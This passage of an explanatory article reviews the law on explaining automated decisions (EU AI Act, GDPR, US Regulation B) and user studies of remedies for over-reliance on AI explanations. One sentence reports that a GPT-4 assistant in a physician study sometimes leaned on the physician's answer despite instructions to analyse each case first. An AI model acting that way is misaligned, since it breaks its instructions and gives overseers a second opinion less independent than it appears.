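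Even when it applies fully, Article 86 covers only what other EU law does not. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 will matter most when an official makes the final decision but relies mainly on the AI's output.

Günther and colleagues suggest explanation cards could help providers comply with Article 13, and that organisations could use them to write the explanations Article 86 requires. European standards bodies are still drafting the technical standards that providers will rely on, so the cards' legal value is uncertain. The experiments on over-reliance give little reason to think adding a chart would by itself achieve the oversight Article 14 requires.

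### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law imposes a narrower but more specific duty, which covers credit but not public benefits. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), rules out reasons such as failing to reach a qualifying score.

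The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which amounts to a legal requirement for faithfulness. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. An accurate notice can therefore leave the applicant unsure what to change.

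The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either people who only just passed or applicants as a whole. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against people who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
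| Savings | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 5 | 7 |

The main reason is length of residence in one comparison and savings in the other. As with Shapley values, the order of the reasons depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. Both methods suit a scorecard that gives separate points for each factor. A complex model has no such points, so the lender must first calculate an attribution and make the choices this involves.

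The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned the reasons lenders must give when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB told lenders that they could tick a reason on its sample forms only if it specifically and accurately described why they had refused the applicant. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among nearly 70 documents it withdrew that day, partly to reduce what it considered unwarranted compliance burdens, as the National Law Review (2025) reports.

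The CFPB withdrew its advice on AI but left the regulation and its comments in place. A lender that uses a complex model must still give specific and accurate reasons, though it now has less official guidance on how to do so.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. None affects the duty to give reasons, but one affects what an applicant can do with them. It removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group, so someone who learns that a postcode led to the refusal may have weaker grounds for a discrimination claim. A lawsuit asking a federal court to overturn the rule was pending when the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) published *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

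### Trade secrets, gaming and grounds for a challenge

One of lenders' two main objections to detailed explanations is that competitors could copy a model whose workings are public. This is a good reason not to publish the formula, but a weak reason not to give an applicant a counterfactual explanation, which reveals the model's output for only one other application. Explanation cards reveal more, and someone who collected enough of them could reconstruct parts of the model.

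The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure suits CK's case well, because a judge can compare the formula with her score without making the formula or other customers' data public. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

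The other objection is that applicants will game the system. The applicant with $4,000 could borrow $10,000 from a relative, show the bank a balance of $14,000 and return the money a week later. She would be no more likely to repay the bank. If many people did this, the balance would predict repayment less accurately, and the bank would have reason to retrain the model. That could make the bank's earlier advice useless to people who had really saved.

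Lenders and benefit agencies have reason to choose and check the changes they suggest carefully, because applicants may try to game the decision. A bank could ask for six months of statements, for instance, or recommend paying off debts, which is harder to fake and improves the borrower's finances. But the risk of gaming is a poor reason to withhold explanations altogether, since many facts in an application are hard to manipulate and some cannot be changed at all.

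Facts nobody can change may matter most to someone who wants to contest a decision. The Vienna court's expert in CK's case mentioned factors including date of birth, address and sex. "You would have been approved if you were five years older" is useless as advice but could be important evidence in a complaint. A program designed only to give advice would leave it out. Several different changes could usually have led to an approval, so a lender can also mention savings and omit age.

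An applicant preparing a challenge therefore needs a copy of the data the lender used and several counterfactual explanations, including some that vary personal characteristics. If the lender recorded the wrong balance, the applicant needs to have the record corrected rather than save for two years. The German credit card shows how a fuller explanation could help. It lists an age limit of 26.5 years, which shows that the decision tree uses age. The applicant could not have learned this from the advice to save 100 marks.

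## Which changes to explanations have helped people?

Explanation cards are meant to prevent misreadings by showing when a piece of advice stops being valid. Other remedies change what the explanation compares, when people see it, or how the underlying model works. Researchers have tested several of these on people.

### Answering the choice people were about to make

A doctor who is considering drug B learns little from a list of reasons for drug A, because the doctor needs to know why A is better than B. A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the two options. It compares two answers to the same case, while a counterfactual explanation changes the case to get a different answer.

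To write a contrastive explanation, software has to predict which alternative the person has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for a task in which people choose the best of seven exercises for an invented character. A formula scores how well each exercise fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers fitted one set of weights to an expert's choices and another to lay people's, and used the second set to predict what a person would choose. The software then uses the expert's weights to score the predicted choice and the AI's recommendation, and calculates the difference between them on each feature. GPT-4 turns these differences into sentences.

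One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The AI suggested pilates, while many people would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates improves flexibility more. A one-sided explanation, the usual kind, also covered the intensity of pilates and the fact that Natalie likes indoor group exercise.

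The 628 lay participants did five cases alone, then 14 with support, then another five alone. The last five measured their skill, and the results below account for how they did on the first five. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14 supported cases.

| Support | Correct with support | Wrong advice followed | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
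| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned more than those who saw one-sided explanations. They were about as accurate while they had support, and didn't find the task more demanding. Their test scores were eight percentage points higher, which is less than half a question on a five-question test. The test came straight afterwards, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts. People who saw a contrast with a random alternative scored 41 per cent, which was not clearly worse than the score with the predicted choice. The comparison with no support is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent from the groups with AI but not from the group without it.

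Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. The design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative shown on the screen was wrong too.

No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment, and related studies have mixed results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on software that acts on programmed beliefs and goals, found that contrastive explanations were shorter and raised trust and self-rated understanding. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) had 698 lay people rank six types of explanation. Complete explanations, which listed every cause, ranked highest overall, but people who imagined being refused a loan preferred counterfactual explanations or a contrast with a successful applicant. Neither result shows that people understood more. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted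 Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) measured learning among 85 people using AI study tools. Guided hints produced the largest gains, ahead of a contrastive mode.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Improving an explanation's content helps only the people who read it. Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice. Doctors already used this idea in checklists and diagnostic "time-outs".

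Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested different ways of presenting AI advice to 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third had to click a button to see it. Two comparison groups saw the advice and explanation immediately.

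Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a decision before accepting the AI's advice, reduced over-reliance. People still followed some wrong advice when they would have done better alone. They found the designs that reduced over-reliance most the hardest to use, and liked and trusted them least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the designs that worked. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

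The extra effort may be avoidable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging the AI's draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding cognitive load. Participants thought "what if" questions about changing a step in the plan were more helpful. Asking both kinds of question may have been ineffective or even harmful.

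Other tests are less encouraging. In the exercise experiment, people who chose first followed wrong advice as often as everyone else, and felt less competent and less free to choose. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining why a person's own answer is inferior is especially persuasive, which may have cancelled the benefit of deciding first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours also decided first, but the AI's wrong predictions still misled some of them.

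Forcing people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also make their decisions worse when the AI is better than they are. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians written cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who decided first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after consulting the AI. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians who stuck to their first answers risked missing an improvement. The scores do not show how often physicians followed wrong advice, which forcing is meant to reduce.

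In the transcripts, the AI also sometimes seemed to rely on the physician's answer, even though it had instructions to analyse each case before considering that answer. This reliance would make its second opinion less independent than it looks.

Physicians may reassure patients by forming a judgement before looking at an AI's output. In the scenarios of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when physicians did this.

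### Building models from facts people understand

An accurate chart is of little use to people who don't know what its labels mean. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) address this problem before training the model. They asked lay people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers leaving a telecoms company and one on the body measurements of smokers and non-smokers. A program picked the eight or nine most informative features, then kept the five that people understood best. In the smoking data, age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, which were among the five most informative features.

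The discarded features are not inputs to the model, so a short explanation can cover everything it uses. Hiding the bars for obscure features in a larger model's chart would leave the explanation incomplete. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two classes.

| Features used | Telecoms | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.3% | 83.1% |
| Five most informative | 75.4% | 75.4% |
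| Five informative and understandable | 75.3% | 75.5% |

Preferring understandable features barely lowered accuracy compared with taking the five most informative ones. Using only five features had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by nearly eight points on the smoking data. The true loss may be greater, because the researchers tuned the small models but left the full ones mostly on default settings.

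Rossberg and colleagues then tested text explanations based on SHAP values with 119 lay people. The 59 who rated explanations one at a time gave both versions similar scores. The other 60 compared them in pairs and said they understood the version with familiar features better in 62 per cent of telecoms comparisons and 67 per cent of smoking comparisons. The researchers did not test whether anyone had understood the explanations correctly.

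### Replacing the black box

Rudin argues for the more radical change of using readable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would amount to the same model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, possibly without anyone knowing where in a high-stakes decision. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income.

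Recent comparisons largely support the second point for one type of model, the explainable boosting machine. It learns a curve for each feature, and sometimes a surface for a pair of features, then adds up their values. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measured how often each model ranked a person with the condition above one without it. The explainable boosting machine did so 84.30 per cent of the time, and the best black box 84.40 per cent. The explainable boosting machine also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that black box took 19 minutes. On the same measure, it averaged 91.9 per cent across the 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), against 91.7 per cent for two widely used black boxes. Sixteen of those datasets were synthetic,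 and its lead was larger on them.

Simpler models can perform much worse than black boxes. On one of seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), a black box scored 0.64 (1 is perfect), a decision tree 0.45, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, 0.22. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train.

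The main reply to Rudin is that people may not understand a model even if they can inspect it. An explainable boosting machine with the online merchant's 111 features would have at least 111 curves. Models short enough for a loan officer to follow from start to finish are the most likely to lose accuracy. The apartment experiments showed that people can miss a model's mistakes even when they see all its weights, and the Italian doctors gave their lowest ratings to the one inherently interpretable model they saw. The retinopathy model that marked suspicious patches saved ophthalmologists time, but they read the boxes on the photograph, not the model's calculations.

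This does not refute Rudin's argument for readable models. An auditor can trace exactly how a readable model reached a decision, which no post-hoc explanation guarantees. But a busy professional may still need a short summary of the model.

### Training readers and adding a second explanation

Another remedy is to teach people to read explanations rather than change the explanations themselves. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced an AI scheduling system in eight departments of a hospital in Taiwan. All 156 nurses took a one-hour course on using the system and interpreting SHAP values. Over the next six months, 82 (52.6 per cent) regularly viewed the explanations. Nurses who viewed them more often tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look.

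In a survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that the explanations helped them understand their shifts. The researchers did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it, because the SHAP values explained only a model's estimate of how much work a nurse could take on. A separate program then assigned the shifts, taking account of staffing rules and everyone's preferences. A nurse could therefore understand the SHAP values and still not know why they were given a particular shift.

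One manager reported fewer complaints and said the explanations helped to answer them. But the schedules had also become fairer, which would reduce complaints by itself. Inexperienced nurses' share of night shifts fell from 42 to 27 per cent. Everyone took the course and there was no control group, so the study cannot isolate the effect of training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support helps more when users also learn about AI. But the Italian doctors accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw, even after watching a training video.

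Designers could add a second explanation that fills the most misleading gap in the first, rather than warn readers about everything the first leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient at risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows cholesterol as the largest factor, so the patient may conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual explanation shows that the prediction would change with lower blood pressure and more exercise. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might conclude that cholesterol hardly matters, which the attribution corrects.

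They propose choosing the second explanation, Y, by how much it adds to the first, X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in explanation Y, and I(X; Y) is the part it shares with explanation X. The two explanations need some overlap so that readers can see how they fit together. The formula is hard to apply because the suggested measures of information, such as an explanation's length or number of features, are weak indicators of what a reader learns from it.

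Xuan and colleagues leave user studies to future work. A second explanation takes time to read, and readers can misunderstand it too, as some of the cardiovascular staff in Germany did with the counterfactual table.

### Tests on experts doing real work

Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to carry out the actions they recommend and measure the effects in realistic settings. Few of these remedies have been tested in a way that comes close to that standard.

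| Remedy | Participants in the most realistic test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 628 lay people | Choosing exercises for invented characters |
| Deciding first | 70 physicians | Diagnosing written cases |
| Understandable features | 119 lay people | Rating and comparing explanations |
| Interpretable model | Six ophthalmologists | Reading selected photographs |
| Editable concepts | 12 dermatology doctors and trainees | Classifying ten images |
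| Training | 156 nurses | Using the system for their own shifts |
| Complementary explanations or explanation cards | None | None |

Only the nurses used explanations in their everyday work, and most of them were staff being scheduled by the system, not the managers responsible for the schedule. The physicians' cases came from real patients, but their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. None of these tests compared professionals' decisions in live work with and without the remedy.
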